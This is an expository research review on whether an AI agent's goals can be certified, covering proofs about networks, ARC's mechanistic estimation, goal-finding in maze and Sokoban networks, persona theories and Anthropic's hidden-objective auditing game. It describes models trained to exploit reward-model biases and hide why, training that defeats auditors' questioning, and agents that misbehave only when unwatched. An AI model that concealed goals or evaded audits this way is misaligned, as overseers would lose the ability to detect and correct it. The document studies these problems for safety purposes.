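### Larger networks

Researchers had to write the early proofs by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes a way to generate such proofs from a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but describes several layers at once. When applied to a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the method gave useful bounds only within single layers of one type, not for the whole model.

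Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined whether the features in a sparse autoencoder reflect what the model computes. In one example, an auditor sees features related to growing a pathogen and blocks the request. When the request is reworded slightly, the dominant features concern workplace culture, and the auditor would let it through.

For GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, researchers proved limits on how far an autoencoder can depart from the model on inputs close to a given sentence. In later layers, the gap was arguably too large for meaningful interpretation. Retraining the autoencoder at one layer cut the proven limit by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 most active features provably survived a rewording. This is partly because GPT-2 is itself sensitive to wording. Its next-word prediction changed in 21% of cases when the researchers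 replaced one word with a synonym. The proofs also treat each layer separately, because current verification tools cannot track a set of inputs through the full model.

Another approach is to build networks that are easy to verify. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) does this for small circuits, after attempts to find suitable ones in trained networks failed. It explicitly does not aim to verify arbitrary language models end to end. Two agents could agree on a design that is easy to verify, as with Dai's jointly built successor, if such designs ever become capable enough for the agents' purposes.

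For now, useful guarantees about a network's performance across all its inputs come from toy networks.

### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggested that one way around the accumulating errors is to assume they are typical rather than as bad as possible. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, is pursuing this idea. It is looking for mechanistic estimates, which predict a network's average behaviour from its weights without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Such an estimate can be wrong, but it might work where a proof is infeasible.

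The main attraction of estimating a network's behaviour from its weights is that the estimate could in principle reveal rare betrayals without anyone having to find an input that triggers one. A system that betrays on one input in a billion has a 99.9% chance of passing a million random tests.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) results on trained networks are still limited to very small ones. The main task in ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a network with 10 parameters that reads two numbers, the researchers calculated from the weights that it should fail about once in 13,000 tries, which is very close to the measured rate. They more or less understand a network with 32 parameters.

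ARC's researchers do not understand a network with 432 parameters. They worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons do (one keeps track of roughly the largest number so far), but could not use this to estimate the network's accuracy well. ARC would regard it as a major breakthrough to match the efficiency of random sampling in making such estimates for this network and others like it. Gross and colleagues studied larger networks, but their work counted even a loose bound as a result.

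ARC has made much more progress on untrained networks, whose weights are random. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes a method that passes an approximate probability distribution through the layers instead of individual inputs. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation. It could also sometimes estimate, to within 30%, the probability of events 100 times too rare for sampling to measure. But the method depends on the weights being random, and training gives them structure that it does not yet account for.

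Depth is a problem here too. In a 2026 contest that ARC ran with AIcrowd, entrants estimated the average outputs of random networks with 32 layers and 2.1 million parameters. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. One participant's summary, *A technique census of Phase 1*, reports that the gain from ARC's reference method shrank from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32. The second phase used wider and shallower networks, with 16.8 million parameters, to give methods like ARC's a better chance.

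ARC conjectures that some mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as sampling. It had also hoped that one can always do strictly better. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports several problems where this stronger claim holds, but also a counterexample to it in general, which an internal OpenAI model found. The counterexample does not refute the weaker conjecture.

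Even a good estimator might not be enough for a counterparty. ARC's results on random networks concern the average error over many sets of weights, but a hostile owner of the target could look for weights on which the estimate is wrong.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

According to Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s, no single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem can seem to rule out verifying what an AI system will do, but its proof relies on programs that may run forever.

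A fixed network that reads texts of limited length always finishes and has a finite number of inputs, so in principle someone could run it on all of them, as Gross and colleagues did with theirs. With 100,000 possible word fragments and texts 1,000 fragments long, there would be 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs, far too many to run in practice. The obstacle is the amount of computation, and Rice's theorem does not rule out a shorter proof.

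The theorem does apply to agents with unlimited memory and time, such as a network that can keep writing notes and running programs. Even then, it only rules out a method that gives the right answer for every agent. DUPOC doesn't need such a method, because it defects whenever it finds no proof. A counterparty could likewise refuse to deal with any agent it cannot certify. If the deal also limits the agent's memory and number of steps, the problem becomes finite again.

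A more troubling limit is that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient inspection of a finished network can find certain hidden behaviours. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher explains ARC's answer, which is to watch the training process and record each piece of structure as it forms. A counterparty that receives only the finished weights cannot do this. It would need the owner's training records and some assurance that they are genuine.

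### If AI systems write the proofs

People have done much of the work so far, but AI systems are taking over more of it. For example, Claude models wrote most of the Lean proofs for Duclaux and colleagues. Paul Christiano, who is ARC's executive director and worked on the original proof-searching programs, writes in *returning to arc* (2026) that language models can increasingly automate ARC's technical work. If the same happens with proofs about networks, the size of the networks that people have managed so far will be a poor guide to what is possible.

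People would not have to understand the explanations either. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) allows an explanation to be as large and incomprehensible as the network, provided that an algorithm can use it.

However, better provers only make it easier to find proofs that exist. If the leftover errors in a network cancel for no reason that can be stated, there may be no short proof to find. Christiano is betting that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than training a network to produce it, though he puts the odds below 50%. He notes that today nobody can predict from the weights of GPT-5.6 how often it will solve a simple class of maths problems, although anyone can measure the rate. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete.

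### Deciding what to prove

Even if proofs took less computation, they would still require a formal definition of the property being proved. The method that Gross and colleagues used works for any measure of performance with such a definition, such as whether a model outputs the largest number, but nobody has formally defined "will not betray its partner".

One option is to define bad outcomes instead of goals. ARC imagines a second program, a catastrophe detector, that classifies the target's output as catastrophic or not. One could then ask how often the detector would go off, which has a definite answer. But a detector can leave things out, just as a list of forbidden actions can. A command to shut down a server could be maintenance or sabotage, depending on what else is happening in the computing centre, so the detector would also need an accurate model of the centre.

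The answer also depends on which inputs the target will receive. ARC would estimate their distribution from real examples, reasoning that nature, unlike a trained model, has not been optimised to fool anyone. That assumption is weaker in a deal between rivals, because the target's owner can also send it inputs, including a secret signal to betray the other party.

ARC's plan eventually requires a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs, or the states of the world they lead to, by how good they are. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes this as the most neglected part of the agenda. One difficulty is distinguishing an AI that makes the world better from one that makes its user believe the world is better.

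The other option is to prove that the target contains a representation of G and uses it to choose what to do. This would be closer to a claim about goals, and it might cover situations that nobody thought to list. But first someone has to establish what such a representation looks like in a real network. The clearest example so far comes from a small network that solves mazes.

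## A maze-solving network whose target was found inside it

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained the network to find a piece of cheese in a maze. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward, and they gave a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese. The network has 3.5 million weights. It receives a small colour picture of the maze, and at each step it moves one square or stays put. The researchers trained it on 100,000 randomly generated mazes, all with the cheese somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner.

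This training barely distinguishes between two goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, investigated which goal the network had learned, first by moving the cheese and then by examining the network's internals. As far as they knew, nobody had located a goal inside a trained network of this kind before.

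### Moving the cheese

The researchers let the cheese appear anywhere and collected 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In the rest it often headed for the corner, and in some it reached neither. Researchers call heading for the corner goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a goal its developers did not intend.

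A simple statistical model using three distances in the maze predicted the network's choice correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The network was less likely to go for cheese that was far away. Straight-line distance seemed to matter as well as the number of steps, although an agent that plans efficient routes would consider only steps. So neither "it wants the cheese" nor "it wants the corner" describes the network well, and "it wants both and takes the length of the route into account" is not quite right either.

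Langosco's group trained 15 such networks with the same reward, varying only the size of the block where the cheese could appear. Networks trained with a block one or two squares wide did not pursue cheese outside the corner region, but those trained with larger blocks did at least some of the time.

### The channels that tracked the cheese

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, each a rough map of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at these maps with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels that were active at the cheese's location.

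To test whether the network uses these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. When the other maze had its cheese in a different place, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. The channels therefore carry the position of the cheese, but the 11% suggests they carry something else too.

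The researchers then tried to redirect the network by setting a single activation in one channel, out of 32,768 activations at that stage, to a high value at a point they chose. The network often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, but it was harder to redirect to places far from its usual path to the corner.

To measure this, the researchers removed the cheese and calculated how likely the network was, per step, to follow the shortest path to the chosen square. The average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These averages don't measure how often the network reached the square. At 0.647 per step, it would have about a 1.3% chance of taking ten correct steps in a row, although it can still come back after a wrong turn.

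Moving the real cheese to a square steered the network there more effectively than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network contains other cheese-seeking circuits they had not found. A counterparty could not rule out cheese-seeking by checking the 11 channels, even in a network this small and with no one trying to hide anything.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

More recent work has read the plans of game-playing networks in greater detail. Much of it uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can get stuck permanently by pushing one into the wrong place. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict from a network's activations which way it would later push a box off each square. Together, the probes' predictions formed connected routes from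 boxes to targets, and these routes improved when the network had extra time before its first move.

The researchers then edited the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the activations to make the network take the long route. The edits worked in 90% to 99% of attempts for the agent's path, depending on the layer, and in 56% to 81% for the path of a box. Random edits of the same size worked in about 30% of attempts for the agent's path and 4% to 32% for the path of a box.

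Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read such plans without probes in a similar network, because individual channels hold the future moves in one direction. Erasing the information that 59 of these channels carried over from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the network's other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. They also found that the network builds a plan by extending paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and pruning those that run into obstacles. Strengthening the weights that extend paths enabled a network trained only on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level. This is good evidence that they understood the mechanism, since they could use it to control the network outside its training conditions. Still, they could find no pattern in 21 of the 96 channels.

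By reading the network's plan, an observer can learn what it is about to do in one level. If the agents that want to pool their computing centres could read each other's plans this way, one might see the other's plan to steal and shut off access before the theft. But a plan exists only once the situation has arisen, so reading it is more useful for monitoring a deal than for deciding whether to enter one.

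The edits by Bush and colleagues changed the route, but the boxes still ended up on targets. None of the channel groups that Taufeeque and colleagues list represents the goal of getting the boxes onto the targets. Some channels mark where the targets are, and the weights start paths from there. The goal seems to be implicit in how these parts work together.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

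In the smallest version of the maze, a corridor with the agent in the middle, the cheese is always at the right-hand end during training. An agent that wants the cheese and an agent that wants the right-hand end both go right every time, so an observer who starts out giving each goal a probability of 50% is still at 50% after 100,000 corridors. Putting the cheese on the left would distinguish the two agents. But an agent that wants the cheese except when the corridor has a red door would also pass that test, and there is always another exception that nobody has tested.

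Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) pointed out that any given behaviour is optimal under many different rewards. One of these is a reward of zero for everything, which makes all behaviours equally good.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which rewards remain possible for several kinds of data, even with an infinite amount of it. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. One can take any reward R and add a term that depends on a number Φ attached to each state:

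R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the agent takes action a in state s and ends up in state s′, and γ is how much it values a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. Along any path, each state's Φ is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so all the Φ terms cancel except the one for the starting state. The best behaviour is the same under R and R′ in every environment, so it doesn't matter to a counterparty which of them the target has.

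Other ambiguities are dangerous because they only show up when the environment changes. Suppose two agents have access to a rival's files, and an auditor watches at random half the time. The agents can't tell in advance when the auditor will be watching. The first agent values copying the files at −1 whether or not it is watched. The second values copying them at −10 if it is watched and +8 if it isn't. Both therefore expect −1 from copying, and neither does it. If the audits stop, the first agent still expects −1, but the second now expects +8 and copies the files.

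Skalse and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. If an agent's reward can depend on what happens after it acts, and the new environment differs from the old one in enough places, the agent's behaviour in the old environment is compatible with essentially any goal in the new one.

More varied observations can help. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies what an observer can learn by watching the same agent in sufficiently different environments. In the example, an examiner could lower the audit rate to a quarter. The agent with the split values would then expect 0.25 × (−10) + 0.75 × 8 = 3.5 from copying, so it would start to copy. This works only if the agent believes the lower rate is real and does not recognise the trial as a test.

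### Bad goals or bad planning

Observing the agent in every possible situation would still not be enough to identify its goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a reward R and a planner p that turns the reward into behaviour. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). If nothing is known about the planner, any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner, however irrational, would turn that reward into that behaviour.

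For example, an agent that always walks to the cheese may love cheese and plan well, or it may hate cheese and always pick the worst available action. In general, reversing both the reward and the planner gives the same behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, fails here. Reversing both parts adds almost nothing to the length of the description, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. Some useless explanations, such as "the agent wants to do exactly what it does", are among the simplest. To get further, an observer must assume something about what counts as roughly rational, and cannot get that assumption from observation alone. People make such assumptions all the time when they judge each other, and they often agree, so they must share them.

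The reason for a target AI's behavior matters when the AI changes. If it stayed the same, a counterparty that knew how it would behave in every situation would not need to know why. But an agent that has never stolen anything because it is bad at planning thefts may start stealing once its owner upgrades it, while one that does not want to steal should get better at avoiding it.

### What the weights can add

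All of these results concern an observer who sees only behaviour. To see what access to the internals adds, suppose the corridor agent is a network with two weights, a and b. Its input c is +1 if the cheese is on the right and −1 if it is on the left. The network computes

score = a × c + b

and goes right if the score is positive. So a is the strength of its pull towards the cheese and b is the strength of its pull towards the right-hand end.

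| Network | a | b | Score in training | Score with the cheese on the left | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly cheese-seeking | 2 | 1 | 3 | −1 | Left |
| Mostly end-seeking | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |

The two networks produce exactly the same output in training, but anyone who can read the weights can tell them apart at once, without moving the cheese.

The network could also have an input t, with weight d, that is 1 if there is a red door and 0 if not. No training corridor has a red door, so t is always 0 during training and d stays at its starting value. An examiner who knows what t stands for can still read d and predict how a red door would affect the network. But in a real network, nobody has a list of the inputs that matter or of what each weight responds to, so a goal that depends on something absent from every test might look like a few weights that do nothing.

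Reading the weights also requires someone to decide which parts to call goals and which to call beliefs. Mini and colleagues recorded the difference between a network's activations with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted that difference while the network ran. The network became much less likely to go for the cheese, as if its goal had changed. But in many mazes it behaved just as it did when the researchers hid the cheese, and adding the difference instead did not make it more likely to go for the cheese. The edit may have changed what the network detected in the maze without changing its goals.

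A network's internals can make some explanations much less plausible, though. In the Sokoban network, some weights track how moves change positions, and other parts mark the targets. It would be strange to call this a machine that hates targets and plans perversely. Calling one part a planner and another a goal still relies on assumptions about what planners and goals look like, but these are easier to defend than assumptions about behaviour alone. It is much less clear what to look for in a large language model.

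### Goals as patterns in behaviour

A system may have a goal without containing any representation of it for interpretability to find. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system has a goal if one can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent with that goal. He recounted how the designer of one chess program said that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. This description helped to predict the program's play, but nothing in its code represented that thought. The tendency came from many rules working together.

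On this dispositional view, a goal is a pattern in what a system would do across many situations, including ones that never arise. The cheese-tracking channels help produce that pattern, but finding them is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding the goal. A certificate would be a claim about how the system behaves over a stated range of situations, and interpretability would be a way to predict that behaviour where testing is impossible.

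Some of the puzzles about identifying goals then look less serious. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in every possible situation, Dennett doesn't have to say that one of them is the real one. He also assumes that the system is roughly rational, which rules out the agent that hates cheese and always chooses the worst action. Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer must make this kind of assumption. But the red door remains a problem, because the agents in that example behave differently when one appears.

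The view also implies that some systems, arguably including the maze network, have no goal precise enough to certify. "It seeks the cheese" is right 71.4% of the time when the two routes split, and the best available correction involves a list of distances. A counterparty could perhaps certify such a system for particular mazes, but a general statement of its goal would be misleading.

### Language models and the characters they play

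A language model may have stable goals of its own, much as the maze network has pulls towards the cheese and the corner, or the goals may belong to characters that the model plays. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the second possibility in detail. A language model first learns to predict huge amounts of text, and to do that well it must learn to simulate the people and fictional characters in it. Developers then train it to respond as a helpful assistant. According to the persona selection model, this later training mostly picks out and refines one character, the Assistant, and users are in effect talking to that character.

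The idea explains some otherwise odd results. When researchers train a model to write insecure code that users didn't ask for, it may also start to express a wish to harm people. This does not happen if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. The two kinds of training point to different characters, because a person who slips flaws into someone's code is probably malicious, while a person who does so on request is just following instructions.

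*The Assistant Axis* (2026) mapped the activations of three open models as they played 275 roles, from editor to jester, and located the default Assistant among them. Marks and colleagues report that the Assistant sits near helpful, professional human characters, and that some conversations, including emotional ones, can make a model drift away from the Assistant. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), training a model only on stories about human characters changed how the Assistant behaved, even though the stories gave no direct evidence about the Assistant's character.

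Other findings suggest that something more stable lies beneath the persona. *ANIMASK* (2026) had models play characters in simulated stories and compared each decision with the one the same model made without the character. One character, Isolde Varne, places her own supremacy above any moral restraint. At a point where this calls for force, she backs down, as the model does without her persona. Characters could describe themselves accurately in interviews and still decide as the model would have without them, which is a reason not to rely on what a system reports about its own goals. This does not refute the persona view, because the Assistant may still be shaping the other character's decisions.

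Marks and colleagues describe a similar case. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to decide between a task the model likes and one it dislikes, and let it continue the user's words. It wrote the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Before its training as an assistant, the model typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances. Either the underlying network has acquired preferences, or the Assistant's traits carry over into text that is not the Assistant's.

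How far the persona selection model goes is therefore an open question, and the answer determines what a certificate would apply to. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs characters and has no goals of its own. At the other, it is like a shoggoth, an alien creature from horror fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask.

| View | Where the goals are | What a certificate would have to cover |
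|---|---|---|
| Operating system | In the characters | The Assistant, and any context that could change or replace it |
| Router | In the characters, and partly in the mechanism that chooses between them | Every character that might take over, and what triggers the switch |
| Masked shoggoth | In the underlying network | The network itself, including goals that no character expresses |

Even on the operating-system view, certifying the weights would not be enough. The same weights can run many characters, and the target's owner can change which one is active by rewriting the instructions. The two sides would have to keep the instructions unchanged for the length of the deal and watch for the character drifting in long conversations.

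The router view creates a subtler problem, because a system can deceive a user without any of its characters lying. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob honestly doesn't know about them, so his denial would mislead the user without being a lie. Similarly, a character that sincerely intends to keep a deal might play the agent that negotiates access to a rival's computing centre, while a character that doesn't intend to keep it might play the agent that later uses the access.

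If the shoggoth view is right, a study of the Assistant could miss the goals that matter most. Marks and colleagues see little sign of such hidden goals today. For instance, outside conversations, assistant models mostly continue text as ordinary predictors would, with no apparent agenda. They also argue that auditing is easier if the persona view is right, because harmful traits should then resemble human ones, such as resentment or ambition, and use representations that researchers can study in ordinary text. But they acknowledge that current tools may be better at finding these familiar representations than new ones, and that much more reinforcement learning could produce goals that belong to no character.

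The persona view may well be good enough for predicting everyday behaviour. But a counterparty with a lot to lose has to worry about the rare cases where the views predict different behaviour, and it can't yet tell which one is right. Researchers can test their tools without settling that question if they know in advance what the model has learned to pursue. This is why Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked teams to find it.

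## The 2025 audit of a model trained with a hidden objective

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic investigated a language model without knowing what their colleagues had trained it to pursue. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) calls this an alignment audit, meaning a structured search for undesired goals or behaviours. The model's hidden objective was to get high scores from software that developers use to rate responses during training, which was odd but mostly harmless.

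That software is called a reward model. Developers train it to imitate people's judgements of a chatbot's answers, then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. But reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot with information about those mistakes could exploit them instead of giving people what they want.

### How the model got its objective

The researchers invented 52 such mistakes, which they called biases. According to one, reward models like recipes that contain chocolate, even if the recipe is for an omelette. According to another, they like a poem to end with an extra verse about the poem itself. A few were harmful, such as a dislike of answers that tell the user to see a doctor. The researchers then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, in three ways:

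1. They trained it on a large number of made-up blog posts, academic papers and other documents that described the 52 biases as real. This gave the model the information but did not make it act on it.
2. They trained it to exploit 47 of the biases when it answered users, and left out the other five.
3. They trained it never to admit why it behaved this way, because without this training it readily said that it wanted a high score. Part of the method was to teach it that reward models penalise such admissions.

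The finished model also exploited the five biases the researchers had left out, and new ones they described to it only during testing. The only connection between chocolate omelettes and verses about poems is that the model had learned that reward models like both. Anthropic therefore says the model has the objective of doing whatever it believes reward models rate highly, and calls this reward-model sycophancy.

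During training, a model that had only learned 47 habits would have behaved just like one that wanted high scores. The five biases left out of training distinguish the two, because a model that wanted high scores would be expected to exploit those as well. This argument infers a goal from behaviour, in line with Dennett's view of goals.

Other Anthropic researchers later looked for the objective inside the model. They found a feature for the invented biases that was active in all 100 short prompts when these were formatted as a chat with an assistant, but in only one without that format. This suggests that training had attached the objective to the Assistant character. In one poem, turning down this feature and several related ones cut the chance of an extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

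The results for chocolate were less clear-cut. When the model recommended chocolate for a soup, the recommendation came mostly from features unrelated to reward models. So the model had partly learned a habit of adding chocolate. Even in a model built to have one objective, that objective explained some behaviours better than others.

### The blind game

Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with the model. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, while the fourth could only send the model text and read its replies. Samuel Marks, one of the lead researchers, said such audits take a few days.

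After the teams had investigated freely, the organisers told each team about one of the 52 behaviours. The team had to explain what caused it and list other behaviours with the same cause. To be correct, the team had to say that the model exploited systematic errors in reward models and identify the biases.

Direct questions revealed little. When asked why it had put chocolate in a sushi recipe, the model replied that chocolate adds depth of flavour. Indirect approaches revealed more. The model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. Auditors also wrote the start of a supposedly private note about what the model should remember not to mention, and when the model finished the note, it sometimes wrote that it should not mention reward models.

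All three teams with the weights and training data succeeded. The key step was finding the documents that described the biases, which were a small part of the training data. The teams could then read the list in those documents or ask the model for everything it knew about reward-model biases. The fastest team found the documents after 90 minutes of work by one researcher.

The fourth team, which had neither the training data nor the model's weights, failed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and Anthropic also calls access to the data crucial. The game alone is weak evidence for this, because the lack of weights could also explain the failure. Only one team worked under these conditions, and another might have been better at getting the model to reveal its objective.

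### What the features added

The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into features. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. The team gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and browsed the features that became active. One feature responded most strongly to documents about reward-model biases, which led the team to the planted documents.

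The researchers were astonished at first because they seemed to have extracted information that the model had learned but would not reveal. Then they noticed that the sentence and the documents are both about AI systems behaving in unintended ways, so the feature might just respond to that topic. To check, they used the same sentence as a query in a semantic search, which ranks texts by how close they are in meaning. The search found the planted documents equally well without using the model.

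The features did better than the search on a different problem, explaining a behavior the auditor has already seen. When the model adds chocolate to an omelette, for example, a search of the training data for similar texts finds only more recipes. Most of the features active while the model writes the recipe are about cooking, but some are about reward-model biases. By switching these on and off, the researchers showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. This is much closer to reading a motive than the search was. Anthropic nevertheless says the work does not settle whether interpretability helps with audits in practice.

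The way the researchers trained the model probably helped the auditors too. In the online discussion of *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, one of the researchers explained that the model had read many documents that openly described language models exploiting these biases. The model may therefore have been able to state its reasons, although its training kept it from doing so with users. When the researchers gave it an empty prompt, it revealed information about the biases in 2.4% of samples. The researcher expected that this rate would have been about zero if the documents had been part of the model's original training.

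If a model instead acquires a goal through trial and error in reinforcement learning, the training data may contain no document that describes the goal. A search might then turn up thousands of ordinary tasks and nothing that looks suspicious.

### Automated investigators

People can do this audit only once, because afterwards they know the hidden objective. In July 2025, Anthropic researchers published *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, in which AI agents replaced the human teams. An agent can start again with no memory of earlier attempts, so the researchers could repeat the same audit many times and measure how much each tool helped.

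The researchers' investigator agent could talk to the model, search its training data and inspect its features. It solved the game in 13% of runs. It often stuck with an early hypothesis. When they ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent pool the findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

Both semantic search and interpretability tools were key to these successes, but the interpretability tools also depended on the training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on data that lacked the planted documents.

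A sparse autoencoder learns features for things that come up often in its own training text. Without the planted documents, it is unlikely to learn a separate feature for reward-model biases. In a newer version of the audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deliberately left the documents out. Their sparse autoencoder still had features for individual quirks, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the reason behind them all. To find a hidden goal with this tool, a counterparty would already need data about that goal.

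Having more data did not always help either. In the same study, agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training did better than agents that could search all of it. The agents tended to assume that the problem had arisen in the later stages, so they looked there first. Those that had only the first-stage data often searched for "reward model" and found the planted documents almost at once. The training data was useful mainly because the answer was written in it in plain English. (With a tool that describes activations in words, agents later managed without it.)

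The paper on the 2025 investigator agents lists several limits. The researchers developed and tested the agents on the same game, so the success rates may overstate how well they would do on other models. The agents also sometimes lost track during long investigations in ways that a person would not. However, agents have improved a great deal since mid-2025, and current ones can probably do better than 42%.

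### An open copy that keeps its secret better

Few people outside Anthropic could study the original model, so Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built a similar one from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights Meta has released (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). They used the same planted documents but replaced part of the training with a simpler method that trains the model to prefer one answer from each pair it is shown. The new model also exploited biases it had not been trained on.

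A version that learned only from examples of high-scoring answers, without comparisons, did not generalise in this way. So two models can exhibit the same trained biases, but one ends up with something like a general objective and the other with something closer to a set of habits. A counterparty that saw only a list of what the owner had trained the model to do could not tell which kind it was dealing with.

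The researchers also gave the copy extra training to keep its secret. They had Claude invent conversations that might make the model confess, then trained the model not to confess in them. Afterwards, it almost never confessed to this automated questioner, even when the questioner already knew the secret.

The training also protected the model against tricks it had never practised resisting. When an auditor had the original model write the user's side of a conversation, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about reward-model biases. When the auditor had it continue a third-person description of the assistant, 11.4% did. With the copy, both rates fell to nearly zero.

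Looking inside the model was more promising. Sheshadri and colleagues used an existing sparse autoencoder for Llama that had not been trained on the planted documents, and examined the 20 features that were most active at the start of the assistant's answers. One of these was also active wherever the model exploited a bias, for example when it recommended films for no reason or urged the user to vote. The same feature was active on the planted documents, which suggests that the model had linked these behaviours to the documents.

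This looks better for interpretability than the results from the automated agents, but the researchers knew what they were looking for. In the original Llama, the feature responds mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry and machine learning. An auditor who did not know the secret might well have taken it for a chemistry feature and not investigated it further. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run a blind game, and they say they do not know whether the feature would have helped a team win one.

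### Relying on such an audit in a deal

These audits do well on the requirement that is hardest for proof-searching programs, because the teams were looking for a goal. Someone who knows that the model's goal is to get high scores from reward models can predict what it will do with a bias it has never encountered. However, the teams did not work out the full list of behaviours from the model's internals, as they had the documents or the model's own account of them.

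The auditors also knew that something was wrong with the model, and they could start from its strange behaviour, such as adding chocolate to sushi recipes. In the example of the two firms that want to pool their computing centres, a hostile agent could be an excellent partner until it had access to something worth stealing. Before then, an auditor would have no strange behaviour to investigate, and the counterparty would not know whether anything was wrong at all.

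Nor did the game test whether auditors can clear a harmless model, because every team received the same guilty one. A team that reports hidden objectives in every model it sees would have looked no worse for it. (The game in Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, did include two harmless models, although its saboteurs had no training in concealment.)

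The rate of false reassurance is just as uncertain. All three teams succeeded, but that would happen about 5% of the time even if each team had only a 37% chance of success. Even many more teams would only have shown how often people solve this one case. The first section's example required 34 hostile systems and no misses, but this audit covered only one system. The three successes were also not independent, because they all depended on the same documents, and without those the teams might well all have failed.

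Marks told VentureBeat he hoped that, in a mature version, a developer would give a new model to the best auditors it could find and gain some assurance if they found no hidden goal. How much assurance depends on how often the auditors find a hidden goal when there is one. Suppose the chance of a hostile target is 10% beforehand and the auditors never raise a false alarm. If they catch 42% of hostile systems, as the pooled agents did with this model, a clean result lowers the chance of hostility to 6.1%. If they catch only 13%, as a single investigator did, it lowers the chance to 8.8%. Both are above the 1% that the deal in the example requires.

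Marks also said that it would be difficult to build such a deceptive model without extensive access to the training process. This would hinder an outsider trying to tamper with a developer's model, but in a deal the target's owner has that access. Anthropic's researchers needed several months and a number of new techniques to make the first model. The replication shows that others can now build one too, and that more training in concealment defeats conversational methods that used to work. Neither project trained its model to hide from a sparse autoencoder, so these results provide little evidence of how well features would expose a hidden goal if the owner had done so.

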